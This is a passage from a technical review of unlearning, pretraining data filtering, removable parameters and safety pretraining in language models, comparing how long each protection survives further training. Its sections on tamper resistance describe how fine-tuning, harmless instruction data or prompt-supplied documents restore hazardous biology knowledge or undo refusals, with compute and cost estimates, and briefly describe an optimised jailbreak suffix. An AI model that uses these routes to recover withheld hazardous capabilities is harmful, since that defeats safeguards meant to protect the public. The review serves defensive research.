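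Researchers have also looked for ways around such limits. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) removes from each unlearning update the part that lies along the retained data's gradients, so that the update does not immediately affect retained knowledge. *SCOPE* (2026), which concerns classifiers, proves that when classes overlap in a certain way, no fixed linear edit can delete one without harming the others, but that an edit can escape this limit if its strength depends on the input. An edit that switches on only for certain inputs looks more like suppression than removal, since the model is unchanged for all other inputs.

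### Features that later training does not touch

Feng and colleagues analyse a network with two weight matrices and no nonlinear step between them, $\theta = W_1W_2$. It trains in turn on pretraining data, post-training data and data for a later, unrelated task. In each stage $t$ it has to reproduce a linear map $A^t$ with as little squared error as possible. The three maps share the same directions and differ only in how strongly they use them:

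$$A^t = U\Sigma_tV^\top.$$

The diagonal entries of $\Sigma_t$ are the strengths of the features in stage $t$. Invariant features have the same strength in all three stages and represent general skills, such as grammar. Inconsistent features are active in all three stages, but fitting the post-training data requires a higher strength than fitting the data from the other two. Specialised features matter only for the post-training data, because inputs in the other stages never vary along their directions.

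In the model, early exposure means drawing a share $\alpha$ of the pretraining data from the post-training data. The first theorem shows that the network learns the specialised features in pretraining only with early exposure. Linear networks whose weights start near zero learn features in order of strength. A feature with strength $\beta$ in the post-training data has an effective strength of $\alpha\beta$ in the pretraining mixture, or zero if there is no early exposure.

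Suppose a specialised feature has strength 8 and the network learns only features above 0.3 before pretraining ends. The network learns the feature if the share $\alpha$ is 5%, which gives an effective strength of 0.4, but not if it is 2%, which gives 0.16. A small amount of early data can be enough if the feature is strong. In the theorem, the threshold is the strength of the inconsistent features in the mixture, so it changes with $\alpha$. If an inconsistent feature has strength 0.2 in pretraining and 2.2 in post-training, the threshold is 0.30 at a share of 5% and 0.24 at 2%, so the network still learns the specialised feature only at 5%.

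The second theorem concerns post-training. Each update to a feature is proportional to its current strength, so a feature that starts at exactly zero stays there. Early exposure allows the network to strengthen the specialised feature. Without that exposure, the network can fit the post-training data only by changing its inconsistent features, which worsens its performance on the pretraining data.

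The third theorem states that the network with early exposure then forgets less during the later task. The gradient of the later task's loss with respect to the whole map is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = 2(\theta - A)\,\mathbb{E}[xx^\top].$$

If $v$ is the direction of a specialised feature, no input in the later task has a component along it, so $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]v = 0$ and the gradient along $v$ is zero. The gradients for both weight matrices contain the factor $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$, so the feature stays the same however long training continues. Training does change the inconsistent features, because the later task uses them and needs them at different strengths.

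The table continues the example with one specialised and one inconsistent feature. It assumes that the later task requires the inconsistent feature to return to 0.2 and that both stages after pretraining run to convergence. The figures are squared errors on the post-training data.

| Pretraining | After post-training | After the later task | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early exposure | 64 | 68 | 4 |
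| Early exposure, stopped before the network learns the inconsistent feature | 4.84 | 4.84 | 0 |
| Early exposure, continued until it learns both | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The theorem covers only the first two rows. It compares the networks when the one with early exposure has learned the specialised features but not yet the inconsistent ones. With longer pretraining, both networks forget the same amount (last row), although the one with early exposure still ends with a far lower error. The example also fails to reproduce an important experimental result. When Feng and colleagues trained models to convergence, those with and without early exposure were almost equally good just after post-training, whereas in the example the two networks' errors differ greatly at that point.

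The published assumptions need a small correction. Feng and colleagues require the strength of an inconsistent feature to rise by more than $2\beta$ between pretraining and post-training. The post-training data alone then gives that feature an effective strength of more than $2\alpha\beta$ in the mixture. The first theorem requires the specialised feature to exceed this, which is impossible because its strength is only $\alpha\beta$. Dropping the limit on $\beta$ resolves the conflict, and the third theorem still follows if post-training brings the features close enough to their intended strengths. The example uses the corrected assumptions.

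The rule that absent features stay absent is also much too strict for real language models. For example, fine-tuning taught Deeb and Roger's model birthdays it had never seen.

### Entanglement and isolation

Chew and colleagues' explanation concerns how much a piece of knowledge overlaps with the knowledge a developer wants to keep, while Feng and colleagues' concerns how much it overlaps with the data in later training. If the knowledge to keep and the later data use the same features, the two explanations conflict. In the linear network, changing a specialised feature does not change the pretraining loss. The loss is therefore flat in that direction, so $\mu$ is zero and the lower bound does not apply.

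Knowledge can be robust to incidental forgetting and still be hard to remove without damaging other knowledge, when the later training data differs from the knowledge to be kept. Suppose a model has features for how viruses enter cells. Fine-tuning on tax law would rarely activate them, so they would survive. Removing them might still damage what the model knows about vaccines, because they are entangled with its medical knowledge.

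Isolation does not protect a specialised feature from deliberate unlearning, because the text used for unlearning activates the feature. In the linear network, a developer could train the feature's strength down from 8 to 0 without changing the loss on either the pretraining data or the later task. The feature would not come back, since a feature at zero stays at zero. Isolation therefore predicts that unlearning aimed at the feature itself is permanent and does little damage to other knowledge, while entanglement predicts damage that grows at least with the square of the amount forgotten.

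Neither prediction matches Deeb and Roger's finding that pretrained facts disappeared from the model's answers but returned after training on other facts. If the facts were isolated features, removal should have been permanent. Entanglement can explain why removing a fact is difficult, but these facts came back, so they had never been removed. Explaining this result requires an account of how a method can block a fact without destroying it, such as the wrapper that Jain and colleagues describe.

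Entanglement can even make a fact less likely to survive unlearning. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how strongly facts in the forget set were connected to one another. Before unlearning, models recalled the most connected facts best, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other predictions, the correlation turned negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, at −0.14 to −0.25. The suggested reason is that each step against one fact also damages the weights it shares with connected facts. These facts were all unlearning targets, so the finding is compatible with heavy damage to knowledge outside the forget set.

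Whether a network stores knowledge in isolated or entangled form depends partly on which form changes its weights less. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) studies a similar two-layer linear network that has to memorise one repeated example. The network can use a direction that no other example uses (isolated storage), or slightly adjust $k$ directions it already uses for general skills (entangled storage). From a suitable starting point, training converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. If memorising the example requires a change of size $D$ in the output, the isolated solution adds $D^2$ to this sum. Under the paper's assumptions, the entangled solution adds at most $(D + D^2)/(k+1)$. With $D = 2$ and $k = 9$, the isolated solution adds 4 and the entangled one at most 0.6, so training does not converge to the isolated solution.

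They also compared natural and random text in a language model of about 344 million parameters. One version saw 100 children's stories 128 times each, and another saw 100 stories with random tokens attached, also 128 times each. Deleting the neurons that seemed to store the repeated text damaged the model more generally when that text was ordinary stories than when it was random sequences. Training stage and repetition were the same in both versions, so neither can explain the difference.

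This does not contradict Feng and colleagues' theorem, because the two models make different assumptions about the data. In Ghosal and colleagues' model, general features can memorise facts, while in Feng and colleagues' network, no other feature can replace a specialised one. A random birthday may be closer to Feng and colleagues' case, and a fact about a famous politician may be closer to Ghosal and colleagues'.

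Confining knowledge to its own neurons also does not guarantee that it can be removed without harming the model. Ghosal and colleagues let the repeated stories update only a reserved group of neurons, but deleting that group still harmed the model, and did more harm the longer the model had trained. The reserved neurons had stayed active during training, so the other neurons had adapted to them.

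Unlearning experiments on models that differ only in early exposure to a subject could help decide between the two accounts. If early exposure isolates the subject, models with more of it should lose less other knowledge during unlearning. If early exposure ties the subject more closely to general knowledge, those models should lose more.

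## Keeping knowledge out during pretraining compared with removing it afterwards

A developer who cannot reliably remove a fact from a pretrained model can instead try to keep the model from learning it, by filtering the relevant text out of the pretraining corpus. In direct comparisons, filtered models have resisted learning the missing knowledge through further training for longer than models that went through unlearning, though the amounts of further training were small compared with pretraining.

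Researchers usually report these results as tamper resistance, the amount of further training it takes to give a model knowledge that its developer kept out or removed. Deeb and Roger retrained their models on other facts, but most of the studies below use text on the missing subject. A model retrained on such text may be recovering old knowledge or learning it for the first time, since even a model that knew nothing about the subject would eventually learn it.

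### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They measured the effect with WMDP's biology questions, which cover fairly harmless knowledge close to the dangerous kind.

The filter used a list of key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the target subject. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The weak filter did the same for the main corpus, but for the last 50 billion tokens of training, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. This cut the share of documents removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% of the compute for training. Every model trained on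 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models saw a little of their text twice.

The original questions are easy to guess, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format that compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer without showing it the options together. The filtered models scored at chance in this format and showed no clear loss on general tests.

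Before any further training, filtering the pretraining data had little advantage over circuit breaking, a post-training method that pushes a model's activations for hazardous text away from their original direction. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But the filtered models were more resistant to further training, withstanding up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over ten times as much as the post-training safeguards.

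*Deep Ignorance* also reports that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions unchanged. Such text teaches little or nothing of the missing biology, so the knowledge that returned after circuit breaking had probably remained in the weights, as in Deeb and Roger's experiments.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens of fine-tuning data is not very much. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand at little extra cost. The researchers expect the main obstacle to be getting the data, and point out that the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make.

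Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. The researchers generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking did protect against this, and adding it to a filtered model gave the best protection overall, but no combination of defenses withstood further training combined with text supplied in the prompt.

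O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology. They had another model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and mixed these into the last stage of training, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that documents rewritten one at a time did not form a coherent set of beliefs. Slocum and colleagues had more success implanting false facts with varied documents that all described the same invented world.

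Filtering pretraining data may work only for knowledge. Earlier models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, so removing them removes the fact, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

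### Filtering single tokens

A harmless document can contain a few sentences on a subject the model isn't supposed to learn. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep such passages or discard the harmless text around them as well.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered only the tokens related to the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related subject the model should still learn. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the corpus. In one version, loss masking, the model still read these tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, removal, a placeholder replaced them. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

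For the same loss on medical text, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering. To express the size of the effect, Rathi and Radford asked how much compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally badly. If a filtered model trained with compute $C$ has medical loss $\ell$, and unfiltered training reaches that loss with compute $C_0(\ell)$, then

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(\ell)}.$$

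At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

These ratios describe the model before anyone trains it further, and they greatly overstate its tamper resistance. To match the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles, the largest model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens of further training as a model treated with RMU. With loss masking it needed 3 times as many, and with document filtering only 1.5 times. The figure for document filtering is far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different safeguards as baselines and measured different things. Loss on medical articles depends partly on their style and vocabulary, which a model can learn quickly, while *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of specific facts.

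Rathi and Radford tested an objection to filtering, that a model needs to know a subject to refuse questions about it. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused both kinds of question at similar rates. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a text is toxic. Consistent with this explanation, the model was poor at telling branches of medicine apart, so a developer could not easily allow some and block others.

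### The same test on protein models

Developers of protein language models, which process amino acid sequences instead of words, already filter pretraining data as a safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this safeguard lasts. The researchers pretrained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each, with and without viral proteins in the data.

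In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it almost unchanged for others. This drop for viral proteins grew with model size because unfiltered models improved faster on them as they got larger. Most of the drop came from retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered models also performed best. Narrower filters mainly affected the viral families they excluded, so the models generalised little from one family to another.

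Reversing the protection took little computation at every model size. The table gives the computation, in units of $10^{18}$ operations, needed to match the unfiltered model's predictions on the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover. The ranges reflect the gaps between the researchers' measurements.

| Parameters | Computation to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 |
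| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 |

Even the highest figure corresponds to less than $80 of rented computing time. Recovery took at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the number used in pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 for someone who already had the data. Most protein sequences are public, so the cost of assembling a dataset, which O'Brien and colleagues rely on as a safeguard, offers little protection here.

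The studies disagree about how recovery changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues report that the share of pretraining tokens needed rises. An important difference is that Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount. The protein result is also less clear for the largest model, which uses 4.1 times as much computation per token as the one with 650 million parameters. Dividing the computation it needed by 4.1 gives 3.4–5.9, which overlaps with the smaller model's 4.1–4.6, so the two may have needed the same number of tokens. Each model comes from a single training run.

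### Unlearning steps during pretraining

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters the corpus, but also uses some of the removed documents to train the model against the subject during pretraining. The subject was again medicine, and the filter removed the 20% of the corpus that a classifier ranked as most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, the model was trained for one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical 5%. Each model was pretrained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

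The table shows how many million tokens of medical articles each model needed to reach the loss of a model pretrained without any filter.

| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 13.5 times |
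| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to the model they had already filtered, so the RMU column shows how much unlearning adds to a filter (a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5), not that unlearning works better than filtering. The comparison between RMU and DETER is more informative. Both start from the same filter and use the same number of medical tokens, but RMU uses them after pretraining and DETER uses them throughout. At the largest size, DETER resisted almost 14 times as long as RMU. The two methods also have different loss functions, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

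A high loss at the end of training did not reliably predict resistance. In the models with 521 million parameters, RMU raised the loss on medical questions slightly more than DETER did, by 5.10 compared with 4.79, but resisted only a tenth as long. Glarou and Jaggi saw a similar pattern when they changed whether ordinary and ascent steps shared running averages of past gradients. In the smallest model, sharing these averages raised the loss on medical articles by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when they were separate, but resistance was about the same. Sharing also raised the loss on biology far more. The extra loss on medicine was almost entirely suppression, which the first few steps of further training removed.

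For an attacker, all of these amounts are small. At the largest size, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. Overcoming filtering alone took 0.10 million tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Matching an unfiltered model is also a modest target, because a model of this size is weak at medicine even without filtering. These figures are not directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which used larger models and tested factual knowledge. By the end of a longer run, the largest DETER model no longer had an advantage over token filtering on medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi also changed the settings for both of these methods at the largest size, so the last row does not strictly continue the trend.

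It is unclear what DETER does to the weights. A filtered corpus still contains some medicine, and the ascent steps may counteract what the model learns from it. They may also organise the model in a way that makes medicine slow to learn, which would be a different kind of protection than not knowing medicine. Glarou and Jaggi leave this question to future work on the models' internal representations.

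### When the unlearning steps begin

Glarou and Jaggi also delayed the ascent steps until 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. They spaced the steps more closely to keep the total number the same, and adjusted each step's strength to keep the loss on general text about equal. In the table, resistance is relative to filtering alone, and the last column is the increase in loss on biology questions compared with the unfiltered model.

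| Parameters | Start of ascent steps | Resistance | Increase in biology loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0% | 3.05 | 1.01 |
| 113 million | 20% | 3.01 | 0.90 |
| 113 million | 60% | 3.67 | 1.18 |
| 224 million | 0% | 4.07 | 0.73 |
| 224 million | 20% | 6.11 | 0.72 |
| 224 million | 60% | 6.78 | 0.96 |
| 521 million | 0% | 13.53 | 0.70 |
| 521 million | 60% | 16.01 | 1.02 |

The latest start gave the most resistance at every model size. The closer spacing of its steps did not explain this, because equally close steps from the beginning of pretraining did not have the same effect. Starting at the beginning did less damage to biology, and this advantage grew from 0.17 in the smallest of the three models to 0.32 in the largest.

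Glarou and Jaggi conclude that early starts become more attractive as models grow, partly because they give up less resistance. The evidence that this loss shrinks with size is weak. An immediate start kept 83% of the resistance of the latest start in the smallest model, 60% in the middle one and 85% in the largest, which shows no consistent trend. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that small models have not yet separated medicine from other subjects early in training, so ascent damages features that all subjects share. This does not fit well with the biology figures, where the immediate start did less harm than the latest one at all three sizes.

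### Confining a subject to parameters that can be deleted

A developer can also let the model learn a dangerous subject but control where the network stores that knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general method for this, in which training text on the chosen subject updates only a reserved part of the network. The developer deletes that part after training.

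Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that sorts the training text into three groups. For text labelled as belonging to the subject, the program computes the gradient as usual but sets it to zero for all parameters outside the reserved part:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \big(\nabla_{\theta_{\text{reserved}}} \ell,\; 0\big).$$

The method switches the reserved part off for some of the text labelled as unrelated, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. All remaining text trains the whole network normally. Switching the reserved part off addresses the damage Ghosal and colleagues saw after deleting their reserved neurons. Wybitul and colleagues used this kind of training for their disentangled models.

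Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They then measured how much biology text it took to bring the models to the same loss as a model trained on the full dataset.

| Method | Biology tokens to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|
| RMU after pretraining | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
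| Reserved parameters, then deletion | 92 million |

Deleting the reserved parameters thus matched the stricter filter, while the model kept more of the neighbouring subjects. However, the model learned everything else more slowly, equivalent to needing about 5% more compute. This general weakness may explain part of the resistance. When Shilov and colleagues compared the model with filtered models that were equally weak on general text, its advantage over the milder filter disappeared later in the fine-tuning run.

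The method's main advantage is that it still works when some labels are missing. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly updates that part too. Cloud and colleagues had predicted this effect and called it absorption. In a test with English and Spanish children's stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million Spanish tokens. This leakage into the rest of the model shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

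In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended this to several subjects and to models of up to five billion parameters. They added a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching modules on or off changes what the model knows, so a single training run produces several versions. Filtering would need a separate run for each version, which would mean five runs in their main comparison. The modular models stayed close to filtered ones at every size, including after further training on about half a million tokens of text on a missing subject.

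With half of the labels missing, the modular model kept out considerably more of the unwanted knowledge than the filtered model. Roland and colleagues express a model's loss as the fraction of ordinary training that would produce it. On subjects that should have been absent, the filtered model's loss was equivalent to 0.85 of full training and the modular model's to 0.60, so both retained some knowledge of those subjects. Roland and colleagues do not know how later post-training would affect the separation.

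In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues applied a similar idea to already pretrained models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks (experts) and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. They added eight new experts to every layer, copied from the existing experts used most for hazardous text relative to general text. They then trained the models further, updating only the new experts on hazardous text and only the old ones on general text. Finally, they deleted the new experts and applied a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

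In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 2026 open model, deleting experts lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%. Putting them back raised it to 80.8%, so they held much of the knowledge. In another model, Intern-S2, deletion alone lowered accuracy only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the final RMU step caused most of the total drop.

The table shows how biology accuracy changed after ordinary post-training on 250 million tokens of instructions, from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science data.

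| Model and method | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, removable experts | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5, RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2, removable experts | 29.6% | 55.0% |
| Intern-S2, RMU | 37.4% | 82.0% |

The RMU rows are strong new evidence that unlearning only suppresses pretrained knowledge. Training on instructions that contained no life-science data restored nearly all of that knowledge, in models several times larger than the one Deeb and Roger used.

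The rows for removable experts need more caution. Jin and colleagues ran the post-training with the new experts in place, where they could absorb updates related to the hazardous subject, and removed them afterwards. This is a fair test for a company that post-trains a model before releasing it, but weak evidence about what happens when someone else trains the released version, which no longer has those experts.

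The same approach can also target behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes routing unwanted behaviour into removable additions to a frozen pretrained model, in experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

### The costs of keeping knowledge out

Developers must decide what to filter before pretraining. If they discover a new hazard or receive a request to delete someone's address after the model is finished, they would have to pretrain again. Reserved parameters have the same limitation, because the subjects must have labels during training. Removable experts avoid a full new run, but they currently need a final unlearning step to reach low scores. For late requests, unlearning may be the only practical option, even though it mostly suppresses knowledge rather than removing it.

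Filters also flag harmless documents and miss hazardous ones. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* finds 98% of the hazardous documents with a precision of only 44%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. Missed documents may matter more. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate with a stricter threshold, though this somewhat reduced performance on other subjects. Losing useful text harmed larger models less.

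Researchers do not yet know whether this holds for much larger models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists several open questions, including whether models that learn more from each example need more thorough filtering, and whether a dangerous capability can emerge from text that a filter correctly classifies as harmless. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering may become more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. In these studies, filtering tends to become more effective as models grow, but the largest filtered model has only 6.9 billion parameters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

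The harm to legitimate use is harder to reduce with better engineering. A model that knows no virology is less useful to people who develop vaccines. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine alone raised the loss on biology questions by 0.44, and DETER raised it by 0.59. Developers who host a model themselves can limit the damage by giving trusted users a fuller version. O'Brien and colleagues suggest supplying the missing documents in these users' prompts. A filtered model's ability to use such documents is the main weakness of filtering, but it becomes useful when the weights stay private. Modules and removable experts let developers provide both the restricted and fuller versions from one training run.

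These arrangements depend on being able to tell dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. In computer security, finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Roland and colleagues accept that when two capabilities overlap this much, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly with any method.

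## Safety training that is added only after pretraining

Most developers leave hazardous knowledge in a model and then train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The knowledge is hard to remove because it comes from pretraining. If behaviour follows the same pattern as facts, further training should remove the refusals first, since they were learned in a short stage near the end, and leave the knowledge accessible. Circuit breaking failed in this way when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia text, and so did RMU in Jin and colleagues' experiments with instruction data.

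Both of those methods hide knowledge, however, and a habit of refusing may not follow the same pattern, because it applies to thousands of unrelated requests and post-training usually teaches it with varied examples. Yu and colleagues' results also count against a simple rule that whatever a model learns last is easiest to remove. Under gradient ascent, their models forgot refusals least when they had learned them last.

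### Why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it more willing to answer dangerous requests. One possible reason is that safety training is added late, after pretraining. Another is that safety training often changes little more than the first few tokens of a response, where the model begins to refuse or comply.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that when Llama-2-7B-Chat learns harmless tasks, such as writing database queries, the gradients are largest for the tokens at the start of each response. Instruction training had made the model assign very high probability to stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", so answers that began differently produced a large loss and a large update. Nearly any new dataset therefore changes the model's predictions for the opening tokens, on which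 refusals depend. A change confined to so few tokens is a good candidate for the thin wrapper that Jain and colleagues describe.

If this explanation is right, refusals are fragile partly because they shape only part of the response. A safeguard that shaped all of it might last longer, even if the model had learned it just as recently.

### Putting safety data into pretraining

The obvious remedy is to teach safe behaviour during pretraining. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Safety Pretraining* on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite the text that scored 1 to 3 so that it explained the harm. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation between a parent and a child about racism. They used the text that scored 4 or 5 to make essays on why harmful requests are wrong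 and dialogues in which an assistant refuses them.

They also inserted a special tag at about 5% of the positions in harmful text, so that the model learned to predict the tag in such passages. A decoding method called SafeBeam extends several candidate responses in parallel and at each step discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next.

All the models then went through instruction tuning that included refusals. Afterward, they complied with almost none of the harmful requests, whatever their pretraining data. Differences in compliance appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with after this step (the attack success rate).

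| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Text that scored 0, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags | about 8% |

All six models appeared equally safe when tested right after instruction tuning. Their safety differed mainly in how well it survived later training, much as *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* found for knowledge of music.

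Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. For hazardous biology, by contrast, filtering was the most durable protection. This difference supports O'Brien and colleagues' view that filtering suits precise knowledge better than conduct.

When the researchers used the tags only in instruction tuning, the attack success rate after mathematics training was about 30%, nearly four times the rate with tags in pretraining. They conclude that fine-tuning does not erase unsafe behaviour learned in pretraining. But the amount of tagged text also differed, since a pretraining corpus contains far more harmful passages than an instruction dataset. The lowest rate probably also depends on SafeBeam, and anyone with the weights can generate text without it.

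### When to introduce the safety data

Much of the same group tested when to introduce safety data in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, January 2026). They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each and added the safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. Before that point, the models trained only on text rated safe, so the model that never received safety data trained on filtered text throughout.

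They tested each model straight after pretraining, then after instruction tuning with refusals, and then after one pass of training on GSM8K. They also tried a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round safety training. For this one, a program spent 500 steps searching for a string of characters that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure". The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

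| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | 20% | 0% |
| Optimised jailbreak | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The model that never saw safety data was the least safe after pretraining, which agrees with the earlier result on filtering. Timing made the clearest difference after the mathematics training. For ordinary sampling at that stage, Sam and colleagues name 20% as the best starting point in one place but group 0% with 20% elsewhere, so the difference between the two is probably small.

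A model that starts earlier also sees more safety data, and the researchers acknowledge in the January version of the study that they did not hold the amount fixed. The extra data could explain why early starts lasted better through the mathematics training than a start at 60%, but not why a start at 20% did as well as or better than one at 0%. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from absorbing general safe text first. The result could also be due to chance. The reported spread comes from repeated sampling of responses, so it does not show how much the results would vary if someone pretrained the same model twice.

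SafeBeam works best when tags are used from the start of training, probably because the model then has the most time to learn what they mark. A linear probe on the last layer's activations also separated harmful from harmless text best in that model. The extra safety did not come from refusing everything, since under ordinary sampling, models whose tagging started earlier complied with slightly more harmless requests. With SafeBeam, however, they refused somewhat more of these requests.

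Neither study tested training aimed at making the model harmful, so their results concern accidental damage. *Beyond Safe Data*, a 2026 conference paper, tested deliberate attacks. Its method inserts short reflections throughout the pretraining corpus on the safety of the preceding text. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, this substantially lowered the success rate of both fine-tuning and prompt attacks.

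### Whether models drift back to pretrained behaviour

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a general reason why late safety training should be fragile. It describes language models as elastic, meaning that after post-training they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

Their argument treats a model as a program for compressing text, since good prediction and good compression are equivalent. Suppose the model has to compress a large dataset $D_1$ (pretraining) and a small one $D_2$ (safety training), and someone adds a still smaller third dataset. The model then fits both of the others less well. Under the theorem's assumptions, the losses of fit $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are inversely proportional to the sizes of the datasets, up to a constant factor:

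$$\frac{\Delta_2}{\Delta_1} \approx \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}.$$

The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further. K2-Horizon's largest model was trained on about 46 times as much pretraining data as supervised fine-tuning data. If the constant is 1, a small disturbance would damage the model's fit to the fine-tuning data about 46 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

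The theorem concerns a model trained on all three datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. It implies that safety data is fragile because there is little of it, and that moving the same data into pretraining should make no difference. The fixed-exposure runs in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* contradict this, since moving data earlier improved retention with the total unchanged. Losing the small dataset faster is also not quite the same as going back to the large one.

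Ji and colleagues test the idea more directly. In one experiment, they saved three checkpoints during a single round of fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on responses from later ones, and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on responses from earlier ones gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The later checkpoints had also been trained on more responses of this kind, which might lower their loss on any such text.

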